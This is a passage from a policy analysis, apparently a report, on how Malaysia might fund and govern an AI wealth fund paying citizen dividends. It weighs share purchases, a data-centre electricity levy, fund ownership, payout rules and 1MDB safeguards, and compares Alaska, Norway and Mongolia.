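Anwar could also argue that Malaysians helped to write the text that trained the models and deserve a share of the companies. If OpenAI gave 5% of its shares to the whole world, each person's portion would be worth about US$5, or RM21, at the company's June value of US$850 billion. If the fund invested Malaysia's share, it could pay each Malaysian less than RM1 a year. OpenAI is only one company, but it is one of the most valuable in the industry.

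The government could add gifts to the fund, but it could not rely on receiving them every year, so it would be unwise to promise citizens a payment that depended on them.

### Buying AI shares around the world

The government could buy shares in companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia on the stock market, without having to threaten or negotiate with anyone. Malaysians would then own a small part of the businesses that earn most of the profit from AI.

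Malaysia would have to pay full price for shares in AI companies. The RM77.5 billion needed for a RM100 dividend is about US$19 billion, which would buy only about 2% of OpenAI at its June valuation. If the government saved RM1 billion a year and earned 5% after inflation, building a fund of that size would take about 32 years, or 17 years if it saved RM3 billion a year. In the meantime, taxpayers would bear the cost through higher taxes or lower public spending.

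The government could borrow the money and start sooner, but this would be risky. If it borrowed RM77.5 billion at 4%, the interest would be RM3.1 billion a year, as much as the dividend. The fund would need to earn 8% a year to pay both without shrinking. If share prices fell by 30%, the fund would lose more than RM23 billion and the government would still owe the full RM77.5 billion.

Buying AI shares at the market price also does not guarantee the fund part of the extra wealth that people expect from AI, because the price already reflects the profits investors expect. If profits grow as expected, the fund will earn an ordinary return, as it would from supermarket shares. It will do better only if AI turns out to be more profitable than investors now think.

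Owning some AI shares still makes sense because they could act as insurance. If AI companies become extremely profitable by replacing large numbers of workers, Malaysian wages may fall while the shares rise. The fund would then have the most money when people needed it most. If AI disappoints, the fund will lose money, but more Malaysians will probably have kept their jobs.

The insurance would work badly if AI replaced many workers but competition kept prices and profits low. Chinese companies already offer cheap models, and most of the gains might go to the firms that use AI. A fund that owned shares in thousands of companies across all industries would be safer than one that held only AI developers and chipmakers, and it would depend less on picking winners.

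Many fast-growing technology companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund would have to sell a few shares each year to pay citizens. Unlike Sanders's fund, it would be free to sell them.

### Local income and global profits

Most local sources would not bring in more money if AI became more profitable. If a foreign parent pays its Malaysian subsidiary only its costs plus 5%, as in the earlier example, the subsidiary earns no more when the parent's AI model becomes twice as profitable, so a fund that owned half the subsidiary would get no more.

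The electricity levy has the same problem. If a new chip did three times as much work with the same power, the company might earn three times as much, but the levy would stay the same. An independent owner such as YTL can charge its customers more when computing power is scarce, but most of the profit from a successful model would go to the company that developed it.

Britain is in a similar position. The New Statesman argues that it cannot even begin the American debate about a public stake in frontier AI companies, because it has none of its own. The magazine is right that Britain, like Malaysia, can't fill a fund the way Sanders proposes, but it is too pessimistic about a public stake, since a country can buy shares in foreign companies even if it cannot tax their worldwide profits.

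Malaysia could combine the two approaches by collecting a levy at home and investing the money in shares abroad. Suppose a levy of 3 sen raised RM290 million in its first year, and annual revenue rose steadily to RM2.2 billion in the tenth, in line with the energy ministry's high forecast for 2035. If the fund earned 5% a year after inflation and paid nothing out, it would have about RM14.6 billion after ten years. A 4% payout would then give each citizen RM19 a year.

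If the industry grew only to about 3,500 megawatts over those ten years, the fund would have RM5.7 billion and pay RM7. The difference comes entirely from how many data centres companies build and how fully they use them, neither of which the government can control.

Anwar could give people more at first by handing out the levy as it came in instead of saving it. On the high forecast, each citizen would get RM9 in the first year and RM71 in the tenth. But these payments would end if Johor's data centres left, whereas ten years of saving would give Malaysians an income that no longer depended on the data centres. A government facing an election in 2027 might still prefer to pay the RM9 immediately.

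## Who would own the fund, and how would it pay citizens?

An AI wealth fund would probably be most practical as a separate account inside the National Trust Fund, which saves petroleum money. Neither that fund nor Khazanah Nasional, the state's investment company, pays individuals. Permodalan Nasional Berhad (PNB), a state fund manager, pays only people who have put in savings. Paying citizens would be easier than choosing an owner, because the government already gave 22 million adults RM100 each in shopping credit in 2025.

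### Four possible owners

Parliament could create a new fund by law or use one of the three institutions in the table. The figures for Khazanah and PNB are for the end of 2025 and come from Khazanah (2026) and PNB (2026). The figure for the National Trust Fund (KWAN, its Malay initials) is for the end of 2024 and comes from Ministry of Finance Malaysia's *Dewan Rakyat Luluskan Rang Undang-Undang Kumpulan Wang Amanah Negara 2026* (2026).

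| Institution | What it holds | Who controls it | Does it pay individuals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statutory fund | Nothing yet | Whoever the Act names | It could |
| Khazanah | RM105 billion after debts | The Finance Ministry owns it and the prime minister chairs its board | No, it pays the government |
| KWAN | RM22.4 billion | The central bank manages it until a new board takes over | No |
| PNB | RM365.3 billion, mostly savers' money | A foundation chaired by the prime minister | Yes, 13.1 million savers |

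Khazanah could start quickest because it has experienced staff and already owns part of Syntiant, an American AI company that has expanded into Penang and created about 800 jobs there. Khazanah earned an average of 6.1% a year on its investments over the seven years to 2025. But it also has RM51 billion of debts and other liabilities, so the law would have to stop its lenders from claiming the AI money.

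Khazanah paid the government a dividend of RM2 billion for 2025, or about RM65 per citizen. Anwar could send that money to citizens without setting up an AI fund, but the ordinary budget would then be RM2 billion short.

KWAN is about to get a steadier income. Petronas, the national oil company, used to decide how much to give it. Under a bill that the Senate passed on 29 July 2026, the federal government must pay in at least 0.1% of its projected revenue, 2% of the dividends it receives from Petronas, and 2% of its share of export duties on oil and minerals. That comes to nearly RM800 million a year, according to Bernama's *National Trust Fund's Net Assets Expected To Double Within 10 Years* (2026). The deputy finance minister, Liew Chin Tong, expects the fund to double in about ten years. That would require a return of about 4.5% a year and no withdrawals. The law takes effect on a date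 the finance minister chooses, according to Bernama's *National Trust Fund Bill 2026 Tabled For First Reading In Dewan Rakyat* (2026).

The new law also lets KWAN accept grants and donations, so an AI company could donate to it. But KWAN can spend only on education, health care and climate change. Liew told Parliament that withdrawals were for contingencies within those three areas, according to Bernama's *National Trust Fund Bill 2026 Passed In Dewan Rakyat* (2026). A yearly cash payment would not qualify unless Parliament amended the law.

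PNB already pays individuals, but in proportion to what they have saved. The government founded it in 1978 to increase the wealth of Bumiputera. PNB paid out RM15.3 billion for 2025, an average of about RM1,170 per saver. Its main fund, ASB, which is open only to Bumiputera, paid 5.75 sen on each RM1 unit. Someone who held the maximum of RM300,000 all year would have received RM17,250, and someone who held RM100 would have received RM5.75.

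If the government put AI money into PNB's existing funds, most of the benefit would go to people with large savings. It could instead buy every citizen the same number of units in a fund open to all citizens. About 18 million citizens, many of them children, have no PNB units now, so PNB would have to open a great many accounts.

A new institution could have exactly the rules Parliament wanted, but it would be expensive for a small fund. If its staff and offices cost RM20 million a year, they would use up 7% of the RM290 million from a 3-sen electricity levy. A separate account in KWAN would avoid most of that cost and keep citizens' payments from reducing the petroleum savings. The main drawback is that the finance minister has a lot of power over KWAN.

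### A shared fund or personal accounts

In a shared fund, citizens have a right to payments but don't own any of the investments. Suppose the fund has RM31 billion, or RM1,000 for each citizen, and pays out 4% a year. Each citizen would get RM40 a year. A baby born next year would get payments too, and when someone dies, the money that paid for their payments would stay in the fund for everyone else. If the number of citizens grows faster than the fund, each payment gets smaller.

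With personal accounts, the government would give each citizen 1,000 units worth RM1 each. Citizens would receive the income from their units and could sell them or leave them to their children. A future government could stop a shared fund's payments by changing an ordinary law, but it would find it harder to take back personal units because the Constitution protects property from seizure without compensation.

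If citizens could sell their units, many would. In 2009 Najib Razak, then prime minister, said that of the RM54 billion in shares the government had allocated to Bumiputera investors, they still held only RM2 billion. A family that needs RM1,000 for a hospital bill is right to sell its units, but after twenty years of such sales the richest families could own most of the fund. The government could forbid sales before a certain age, as pension schemes do, but the family would then have to find the money elsewhere.

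Personal accounts would also need a unit price that can fall. PNB sells and buys back units in its largest funds at a fixed RM1. If an AI fund did the same and its investments lost 30%, everyone would have a reason to sell first, because the first sellers would still get RM1 a unit and the last might get nothing.

A shared fund is the better choice if Anwar wants to pay every Malaysian regularly, now and in later generations. Personal accounts suit a government that mainly wants to help people build savings.

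### Children, emigrants and foreign residents

| Person | Shared fund | Personal accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Child born after the fund starts | Can receive payments from birth | Starts with nothing unless the government buys more units or a relative leaves some |
| Citizen who moves abroad | Loses the payment if the law requires residence | Keeps the units |
| Foreign resident | Gets a payment only if the law includes foreigners | Gets units only if the law includes foreigners, but could then keep them after leaving |

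Malaysia has about 9 million citizens under 18. If the fund had enough money to pay every citizen RM100, it could pay each adult RM141 by leaving out children. A couple with three children would get RM500 if children were included and RM282 if they weren't. Including children would therefore help larger families, which are often poorer.

The fund could also save a child's payments until the child turned 18. At RM100 a year and a return of 5% after inflation, they would grow to about RM2,800, enough to help with a training course or a first motorcycle. But a poor family may need the money more each year, for expenses such as school shoes, than the child will at 18.

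Paying all citizens, including emigrants, would be simple, but a residence test would save money. The test would have to distinguish between a Malaysian who commutes daily from Johor to Singapore and one who has settled in London. Malaysia does not allow dual citizenship, so emigrants who become citizens elsewhere would be ineligible either way.

Malaysia's roughly 4 million foreign residents also have a reasonable claim to a share, because foreign workers help build the data centres and pay some Malaysian taxes. But Anwar spoke only of sharing the gains with Malaysians, and a government close to an election is unlikely to go further, although it could include permanent residents as a compromise.

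### How much to pay out each year

The simplest rule is to pay out whatever the fund earned that year. Another is to pay 4% of the fund's average value at the start of that year and of each of the previous four.

Suppose the fund has RM1,000 per citizen and normally earns 4% a year after inflation. One year it loses 30%, then it goes back to earning 4%, with no extra gains to make up the loss.

| Year | Payment from the year's income | Payment of 4% of the five-year average |
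|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | RM40 | RM40 |
| Year of the fall | Nothing | RM40 |
| One year later | RM28 | RM37 |
| Two years later | RM28 | RM34 |
| Three years later | RM28 | RM32 |
| Four years later | RM28 | RM29 |
| Five years later | RM28 | RM26 |

The average gives families several years to adjust to a lower payment. But it also pays them money the fund has not earned, so by the fifth year after the fall the fund has about RM630 per citizen, compared with RM700 under the income rule, and later payments are lower.

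The income rule does much worse if share prices recover. If the fund regained its 30% loss the next year, its value would rise from RM700 to RM1,000 per citizen. It would pay out the whole RM300 gain as income, leaving RM700 again. The fund that used the average would pay RM37 and keep about RM906.

A more cautious income rule would count only dividends and interest. Companies try to keep their dividends steady, so payments to citizens would fall less in a bad year. But the fund's managers might avoid good AI companies just because they paid no dividend.

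KWAN has a stricter limit than 4%. Each year it may withdraw no more than half of its expected long-term return after inflation, unless the House of Representatives approves more. Liew told Parliament that the fund had earned an average of 6% a year after inflation since 1988. At that rate, the limit would be 3% of the fund, or about RM670 million a year.

However, 6% looks high. Petronas has paid in RM13.5 billion since 1988, and the government has made two withdrawals, RM42 million in 2001 and RM5 billion in 2021, according to Asia Asset Management's *Malaysia’s national trust fund KWAN set for contribution boost, strict withdrawal rules* (2026). If Petronas had paid in equal amounts every year, the fund would have needed to earn only about 4% a year, before inflation, to reach its present size. The 6% could still be right if Petronas made most of its payments recently.

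KWAN's board sets the expected return, with the minister's approval. If they raised it from 6% to 8%, the limit would rise to almost RM900 million without a vote. A fixed rate in the Act, such as 3% or 4% of the five-year average, would be harder for a government to raise before an election.

### What went wrong at 1MDB

Malaysians have good reason to ask who would oversee the fund's money. Najib's government set up 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB), a state investment company, in 2009, and the US Justice Department says officials and their associates took more than US$4.5 billion from it by 2015.

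Most of 1MDB's money was borrowed, and much of it left through deals that looked like investments. 1MDB agreed in 2009 to put US$1 billion into a joint venture with PetroSaudi, a private oil company, but US$700 million of that went to a company controlled by Jho Low, a financier close to Najib. In 2012 and 2013 the American bank Goldman Sachs raised US$6.5 billion for 1MDB by selling bonds. More than US$2.5 billion of this went to shell companies, including one whose name closely resembled that of a real state-owned company in Abu Dhabi. About US$681 million reached Najib's bank account. He said it was a gift from Saudi royalty.

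Najib was prime minister, finance minister and chairman of 1MDB's advisory board, and its major decisions needed his written approval. The people responsible for checking its deals therefore had to question the man who could remove them. 1MDB replaced two auditing firms before a third, Deloitte, signed its accounts for 2013 and 2014. Deloitte later said nobody should rely on those audits. In 2015 Najib replaced the attorney-general during the investigation, and in 2016 the government made the Auditor-General's report on 1MDB an official secret.

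Voters removed Najib's government in 2018, and the new government released the report. Najib went to prison in 2022 over money from a former 1MDB subsidiary. In December 2025 the High Court sentenced him to another 15 years for abuse of power and money laundering in the main 1MDB case, and he appealed. Parliament has given the Auditor-General more power to examine companies that receive public money or government guarantees.

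But one politician can still hold the important posts. Anwar is prime minister, finance minister and chairman of Khazanah. He also chairs the foundation that owns PNB, according to PNB's *Integrated Report 2025* (2026). PNB has a separate chairman and classes seven of its nine directors as independent. There is no sign that Anwar has misused these positions, but the rules for an AI fund should protect the money even if a future prime minister is dishonest.

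### Safeguards for a new fund

The Santiago Principles are 24 voluntary standards that sovereign wealth funds agreed in 2008. They cover a fund's legal basis, management, accounts and investments. Funds usually assess their own compliance, so the principles would not have stopped Najib. They are more useful as a guide to what Parliament should put into law.

**Published holdings.** Under the principles, a fund should disclose relevant financial information, but not necessarily every investment. An AI fund should go further and publish a yearly list of all its holdings, naming whoever keeps them. Had 1MDB done this, journalists could have asked the Abu Dhabi company whether it had really received 1MDB's money. Khazanah reports in its self-assessment that it sends audited accounts to the Finance Ministry and publishes a summary in its annual report. A fund that belonged to every citizen should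 publish its accounts in full.

**Independent audit.** The principles call for an annual audit. The 1MDB case suggests this is not enough if the fund can keep changing auditors. Parliament could let the Auditor-General choose the firm and, if an auditor leaves early, require the fund to publish the reasons within a week.

It should also be clear who receives the audit. The Malaysian think tank IDEAS said in its statement *National Trust Fund Bill 2026 Must Prioritise Governance, Transparency and Parliamentary Oversight* (2026) that KWAN's reports go to the finance minister and that the bill does not require the fund to report directly to Parliament. Liew said on the same day that both houses would receive the audited accounts every year. Both statements could be right if the minister passes the accounts to Parliament, but an AI fund's law should set a deadline for doing so.

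**Limits on withdrawals and borrowing.** Under the principles, a fund should have clear public rules on withdrawals. KWAN had no withdrawal limit in 2021, when the government took RM5 billion from it to buy Covid-19 vaccines. The money was well spent, but the government changed the law by emergency decree while Parliament was suspended. The limit introduced since then would have required a vote in normal times. An AI fund should have the same protection and should not be allowed to borrow, since most of the money 1MDB lost came from lenders.

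**Distance from ministers.** Under the principles, the owner sets the fund's aims and its managers choose the investments independently. KWAN's new law falls short of this standard. IDEAS points out that the finance minister appoints the whole board, approves the investment plan, chooses the main fund manager and can give the board directions. The think tank wants Parliament to examine appointments and KWAN to publish its investment plan. A law for an AI fund could also bar serving politicians from the board and require the minister to publish every direction.

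Ministers would be tempted to use the fund for other purposes. The Finance Ministry already runs a programme to direct RM120 billion from Khazanah, PNB and four other state investors towards national goals over five years. Anwar described it as "not capital seeking passive returns", according to Ministry of Finance Malaysia (2026). That may be sensible industrial policy, but a fund that pays citizens needs good returns. If it had to rescue a struggling Malaysian chip factory, everyone's payment could fall.

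### Getting the money to people

Anwar announced the RM100 credit on 23 July 2025, and people could spend it 39 days later. Every adult citizen received it regardless of income, so a couple with two adult children received RM400. The government set aside RM2 billion for the credit, according to Bernama's *PM Anwar Announces One-off RM100 Cash Aid For All Adult Malaysians* (2025).

Nobody had to apply, because the government used national registration records to credit each person's identity card automatically, according to The Vibes' *MyKad-based SARA disbursement set to benefit 22 million Malaysian adults* (2025). An AI fund could use the same list, which would be much cheaper than creating one. The list for children would have to come from birth records.

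The scheme reached nearly everyone, with a usage rate of 96%, according to RinggitPlus' *Malaysians Have Spent RM3.45 Billion In Sara Aid This Year* (2026). About RM150 million was left at the end of the year, according to The Star's *RM4.8bil of Sara cashless aid used* (2026). The 22 million recipients had RM100 each, or RM2.2 billion in total, so they spent about 93% of the money. The 96% is therefore probably the share of people who used at least part of their credit. If so, about 900,000 adults used none of it, and the others left an average of RM3 each.

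Card terminals slowed down in several places on the credit's first day, when about 850,000 people spent more than RM50 million, according to Bernama's *RM100 Sara Rollout Sees Overwhelming Response* (2025). Ministry of Finance Malaysia's *SARA untuk Semua Disalurkan Mulai 9 Februari 2026* (2026) reports that the government repeated the credit in February 2026 with RM2.2 billion. Bernama's *Nearly RM200 Mln Disbursed As Two Million Citizens Redeem SARA Aid* reports that about two million people used it in the first two days without long queues.

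Anwar called the credit cash aid, but people can spend it only at registered shops, on 14 categories of basic goods, according to Ministry of Finance Malaysia (2025). They can't use it for rent or motorcycle repairs. In March 2026 the average distance to a participating shop was about 10 kilometres, according to Ministry of Finance Malaysia's *Rakyat Manfaat Lebih RM1 Bilion Melalui SARA Untuk Semua Dalam Tiga Minggu* (2026). The ministry hoped to cut this to 7 kilometres by the end of the year by signing up more small shops. Even so, 70% of recipients in Sabah, a largely rural state, had used the credit within about three weeks.

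Bank transfers would suit small payments better, because a 20-kilometre round trip may be worth making for RM100 but not for the RM9 that an electricity levy could pay each citizen at first. Malaysia's existing transfer system, DuitNow, can send money to an identity card number if its owner has linked it to a bank account. The government could put the money on the identity cards of people who have not linked their numbers.

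Sending the payments would also cost money. If it cost RM1 per person, that would equal 1% of a RM100 payment but 11% of a RM9 one. The government could reduce this cost by letting the money build up and paying it every few years, or by adding it to the RM100 credit.

Adding the AI payment to the RM100 credit would be cheapest, but it would easily let the government announce an "AI dividend" without paying citizens more. The levy's RM290 million would cover about 13% of what the credit cost in 2026, and the government could use it to replace tax money while still paying RM100. To prevent this, the government could show the AI payment as a separate amount on top of the RM100.

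## What have citizen dividends done elsewhere, and what else could the money buy?

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. The payments have reduced poverty, and the best-known study found no fall in employment. Norway spends money from its much larger fund on public services instead. Mongolia promised every citizen cash before it had the money, and stopped paying within two and a half years. A Malaysian payment of RM9 a year would be too small to repeat Alaska's results, and the same money would probably do more good as support for people who lose their jobs.

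### Alaska

Alaska's legislators quickly spent an early windfall of nearly $900 million from North Slope oil. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to save part of the oil revenue in the Alaska Permanent Fund. The original plan did not include a dividend, but Governor Jay Hammond wanted one because he thought Alaskans would protect a fund that paid them (Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer 2023, *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes*). The first payment, in 1982, was $1,000.

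Almost everyone who has lived in Alaska for at least a year qualifies for the state's dividend, including children, refugees and foreign citizens with permanent residence (Jones and Marinescu, 2022, *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*). A family of four could therefore receive $4,800 in October 2026.

The fund held $91.9 billion at the end of June 2026, according to Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). The state withdraws about 5% of the fund's value each year, which came to $3.8 billion in the year to June. The legislature divides that money between dividends and public services. The dividend used to be set by a formula based on the fund's average income over five years, but legislators have decided it in budget negotiations since 2017, according to Petersburg Pilot's *PFD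 plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024).

| Year | Payment per person | State election that year? |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,284 | Yes |
| 2023 | $1,312 | No |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Yes |
| 2025 | $1,000 | No |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Yes |

The Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) noted that Alaska's legislators have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020. Surplus oil revenue is another explanation, since it paid for part of the 2024 increase. The 2026 payment included $200 of energy relief, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026), and without it Alaskans would have received the same as in 2025.

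Alaska's 2025 dividend of $1,000 was the smallest ever after inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Governor Mike Dunleavy had proposed about $3,900. The old formula is still law, and Keithley, who campaigns against dividend cuts, writes in *The Friday column* (2026) that it would also have produced about $3,900 in 2026. On his figures, dividends of that size would have cost about $2.6 billion, nearly two-thirds of the $4 billion the fund is due to give the state this financial year.

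Alaska could not easily replace that money. It abolished its income tax in 1980, and the fund now supplies about two-thirds of the state's revenue, according to the corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). To pay $3,900, legislators would have to cut services, bring in a new tax or take more out of the fund.

Keithley regards the cut to the dividend as a tax. Each Alaskan got $2,700 less than the formula would have given, which is 13.5% of income for someone who earns $20,000 and 1.35% for someone who earns $200,000. This is a good reason to raise money through an income tax instead of cutting the dividend, but it does not show that Alaska can pay $3,900 and keep its present services without new revenue.

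The legislature has also neglected to protect the fund against inflation. It can spend the fund's accumulated earnings but not the principal, so it is supposed to move some earnings into the principal each year to keep up with prices. In the year to June 2026, it should have moved about $1.5 billion but moved nothing. The fund's trustees want a constitutional amendment that would protect the earnings too and make the inflation adjustment automatic, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2025 APFC Annual Report* (2025).

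### Norway

Norway's oil fund is worth about US$2 trillion, more than twenty times as much as Alaska's, but it pays no dividend to citizens. The government instead spends some of the money through its ordinary budget. For 2026, it proposed using 579.4 billion kroner, which would cover 26.8% of budget spending, according to the Norwegian Government's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026*. That is about US$10,000 for each Norwegian, spent on services such as schools and hospitals.

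Under Norway's fiscal rule, the government should spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, on average over good and bad years, according to Oil & Gas 360's *Norway to boost spending from Its $2 trillion oil fund* (2025). The government puts that return at 3% a year. It expected to spend 2.7% of the fund in 2026, and the finance ministry says spending should be clearly below 3% in good times to leave a buffer for a crisis, according to MojaNorwegia's *Norwegian government wants to amend the budget*.

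The amount keeps growing along with the fund. The government's budget for 2027 would use 608.4 billion kroner, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, is concerned that Norway increasingly relies on the fund while the risk of a sudden fall in its value is rising. If the fund lost 30%, 3% of what remained would be about 450 billion kroner. That is some 130 billion less than the government's 2026 spending from the fund, a gap of about 6% of the whole budget. The rule would let the government close that gap over several years, but this helps only if markets recover.

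Norway and Alaska therefore have much the same problem, although only Alaska pays a dividend. Once people rely on something a fund pays for, a government finds it hard to spend less. Norway has an advantage because its parties have mostly kept to one rule, while Alaska's legislators negotiate the dividend every year.

### Mongolia

Mongolia is the closest warning for a government that wants to announce a dividend before an election. Yeung and Howes (2015) studied its payments in *Resources-to-Cash*, using documents, interviews and two focus groups. They concluded that the scheme failed, even though it greatly reduced poverty while it lasted.

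Before Mongolia's 2008 election, when copper prices were high, the Democratic Party promised every citizen 1 million tugriks (about US$855). The prime minister, who led the rival party, said the country could not afford it. Soon afterwards his own party promised 1.5 million. Neither party explained where the money would come from, and the payments would have cost 65% of the country's annual output.

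Copper prices crashed later that year, and the International Monetary Fund made an emergency loan on condition that Mongolia gave up untargeted payments. But prices recovered, and in November 2009 the government created the Human Development Fund. The law required the fund both to save mining revenue and to distribute it, with no limit on either.

The government paid each citizen 120,000 tugriks in 2010 and then 21,000 a month from January 2011 to June 2012, for a total of about 500,000 tugriks, a third of the larger promise. Protesters had made the government agree to a payment timetable in April 2010, and it had offered to provide the remaining million tugriks in kind, for example as tuition fees and housing deposits.

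Mining revenue never caught up with the fund's spending. In 2011 the fund spent almost 800 billion tugriks, while its income from mining dividends and taxes was about 300 billion. The government filled the gap with loans and advance payments from mining companies. In 2012 it took US$310 million from a state-owned coal company, which left the company technically insolvent.

After the June 2012 election, the government stopped paying every citizen and went back to paying only for children, at 20,000 tugriks a month each. By then the fund had large debts, and in 2014 it spent about half its money on cash payments and most of the rest on repaying loans. In polls, support for handing out mineral wealth directly fell from a peak of about 20% to about 10%, while state investment and long-term social spending were each about four times as popular.

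Mongolia learned from this, and in December 2011 Parliament changed the election law to stop parties from campaigning on promises of mineral-funded cash. Both main parties signed agreements to support the ban. In 2024 the country adopted a law for a new sovereign wealth fund with separate savings, development and heritage funds, according to The Borgen Project's *Mongolia Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

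### Whether dividends make people work less

Economists expect people to work a little less when they receive money they did not earn. But if everyone gets a payment and spends it locally, shops and restaurants may hire more staff. Jones and Marinescu tried to measure the combined effect in Alaska.

Everyone in Alaska gets the dividend, so the researchers could not compare Alaskans who received it with Alaskans who didn't. Instead, they compared Alaska with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other states, including Utah, Wyoming and Washington, chosen to resemble Alaska between 1977 and 1981. If the two followed similar trends before the dividend and diverged afterwards, the dividend might be the reason.

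From 1982 to 2014, the share of Alaskans with a job was only 0.1 percentage points higher than in the synthetic Alaska. Jones and Marinescu then repeated the comparison for other states and other starting years, where there was no dividend. About 94% of these 1,836 tests produced a bigger difference than Alaska's, which therefore looks like chance.

However, the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, from about 10% of the population to 12%. Most of the increase seems to have come from married women. Some may have cut their hours, and others may have had no job before.

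The employment result is imprecise. The true effect could be anything from a fall of 3.0 percentage points to a rise of 3.3, and a 3-point fall would mean that about one in twenty working Alaskans had lost or left a job.

Bibler and colleagues also doubt that anyone can separate the dividend's effect from the effects of other changes at the time. Construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline had ended only five years before the first payment, and the state had just abolished an income tax with rates of up to 14.5%. A tax cut encourages people to work, so it could have hidden a reduction in work caused by the dividend.

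They avoided this problem by comparing the months after each payment in years with large and small dividends, from 1994 to 2017. An extra $1,000 per person reduced the working week of employed women by 1.25 hours in those months, mainly among mothers of young children. It also raised men's chance of having a job by 1.7 percentage points, probably because businesses hired people to serve customers who had money to spend. Together, these effects reduced total work over the year by 0.8%.

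That is a small drawback, and some parents may have used the time well. In both studies, a dividend of this size did not make large numbers of people stop working. A payment of RM100 a year should have no noticeable effect on how much people work.

### Poverty and inequality

The evidence on poverty is clearer. Berman (2024) estimates in *A rising tide that lifts all boats* that the dividend has reduced the number of Alaskans below the poverty line by 20% to 40% since 1990. Without it, up to 15% of children would have been poor in recent years, instead of 10%. It cut poverty among rural Indigenous people from 28% to less than 22%. Berman corrected the official figures, which leave out much of the money paid to children, then calculated how many people would be poor without the dividend.

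This method assumes that people would have earned the same amount without the dividend. If some would have worked a little more, it overstates the benefit slightly. Berman also found that the effect had weakened since 2000 because the dividend had not kept up with prices.

Researchers disagree about how Alaska's dividend affected income inequality. Berman found that it lowered the state's Gini coefficient by only 0.02, on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has it all. Kozminski and Baek (2017), in *Can an oil-rich economy reduce its income inequality?*, used yearly data from 1963 to 2012 and found that the dividend made inequality worse.

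Berman's result is easier to believe. If one person earns $10,000 and another earns $100,000, giving each of them $1,000 reduces the higher income from ten times the lower one to about nine times. Kozminski and Baek may have measured the effects of other changes from around the same time, such as the end of the income tax, which helped high earners most. Richer families may also invest their dividends and widen the gap over the years, but Kozminski and Baek's data cannot easily show that.

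Mongolia's payments had a larger effect because its people were poorer. Yeung and Howes estimate that 47.1% of Mongolians would have been poor in 2011 without the cash, compared with 33.7% who were, a difference of about 375,000 people. For the poorest tenth of the population, the money was worth 70% of what they otherwise had to spend. These estimates don't account for inflation, which the payments probably made worse, or the debts that Mongolians had to repay later.

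Alaska's dividend also affects health and crime. A review of Alaskan research, summarised in the University of Alaska Anchorage's *New ISER report* (2019), found strong evidence that the dividend reduces obesity among three-year-olds. In the weeks after the payment, incidents involving alcohol and drugs rise and property crime falls. Smaller payments spread over the year might limit the rise in alcohol and drug incidents, but they would cost more to send.

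### What would carry over to Malaysia

Alaska and Norway had a great advantage over Malaysia because oil companies have to produce oil where it lies, so the government there can demand a share. Most of the profit from AI is made abroad, where Malaysia can't demand a share. Malaysia's National Trust Fund, which is funded by oil money, is much closer to the Alaskan model than an AI fund would be. After 36 years, it held about RM720 per citizen.

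Alaska's fund holds about US$124,000 (more than RM500,000) for each of the state's roughly 740,000 people. If Malaysia saved the revenue from a 3-sen electricity levy for ten years and the industry grew as fast as the energy ministry's high forecast, its fund would hold about RM470 per citizen. Alaska's results for poverty are therefore a very weak guide to what Malaysia could expect.

Hammond's political argument may not apply to Malaysia either. Alaskans defend a fund that pays a family thousands of dollars, but few Malaysians would protest to keep RM9. And people who defend their payments may not defend the fund. Mongolians protested in 2010 to get their money on time, and the government borrowed to pay them.

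Malaysia can easily avoid Mongolia's main mistake by setting the payment after the money comes in. Anwar could promise a share of the fund's income, such as 4% of its value, rather than a sum in ringgit. If he went into the 2027 election promising RM100 a year, the levy would at first cover less than a tenth of the cost. The OECD advises countries that want to hand out resource revenue to build a stabilisation fund first, so that a fall in prices doesn't upset the whole budget.

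A fixed payment also loses value when prices rise. In 2011, Iran began making payments to families equal to 29% of the median family's income to offset higher fuel prices, but inflation quickly eroded their value (Berman, 2018).

### The case for paying everyone

Universal cash is simple to run because the government does not have to decide who is poor, who lost a job because of AI, or who would benefit from a course. Malaysia already has a list of all its adult citizens and used it to send them RM100 in shopping credit. Officials also find it harder to steal or redirect money when every citizen knows how much should arrive. After the 1MDB scandal, many Malaysians might trust a cash payment more than a programme whose spending they can't see.

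If AI makes a few companies very rich, a yearly payment would also give all citizens a share as part-owners, without making them prove they need help. The argument for paying it gets stronger as the fund grows. At RM1,000 a year, the payment would matter to most families, and it would reach people whom other programmes miss, such as carers and the self-employed.

The problem is that the payment would start small. A 3-sen levy would raise RM290 million in its first year, and the table shows what that amount could buy annually, before administrative costs.

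| Use of the money | People helped each year | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for every citizen | 31 million | RM9 |
| Cash for the poorest tenth | 3.1 million | RM94 |
| Extra pay after losing a job | 48,000 | RM1,000 a month for six months |
| Training | 100,000 | RM2,900 |

### Targeted aid

Targeted aid gives each poor person ten times as much as paying everyone would, for the same money. In focus groups in Mongolia, the poorest families said the cash was a major source of income and that they spent it on food, clothes and household goods. Some richer people did not bother to collect theirs. Many participants thought the government should have paid only the poor.

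Mongolia first tried limiting payments to poor families. In 2005 it offered those with at least three children 3,000 tugriks a month per child. Parents had to complete a survey and produce identity cards, a marriage certificate, birth certificates and proof of vaccination and school enrolment. Many of the poorest did not have the papers or could not afford to replace them, while some ineligible families got the money. The government dropped the poverty test after 18 months.

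Malaysia could do better because it has good identity records and already gives extra help to poorer households, but it would still miss some people, particularly those whose income had recently fallen. A payment to all children would be a reasonable compromise, since a birth certificate is easier to check than an income. RM290 million would pay RM32 per child.

### Higher wages

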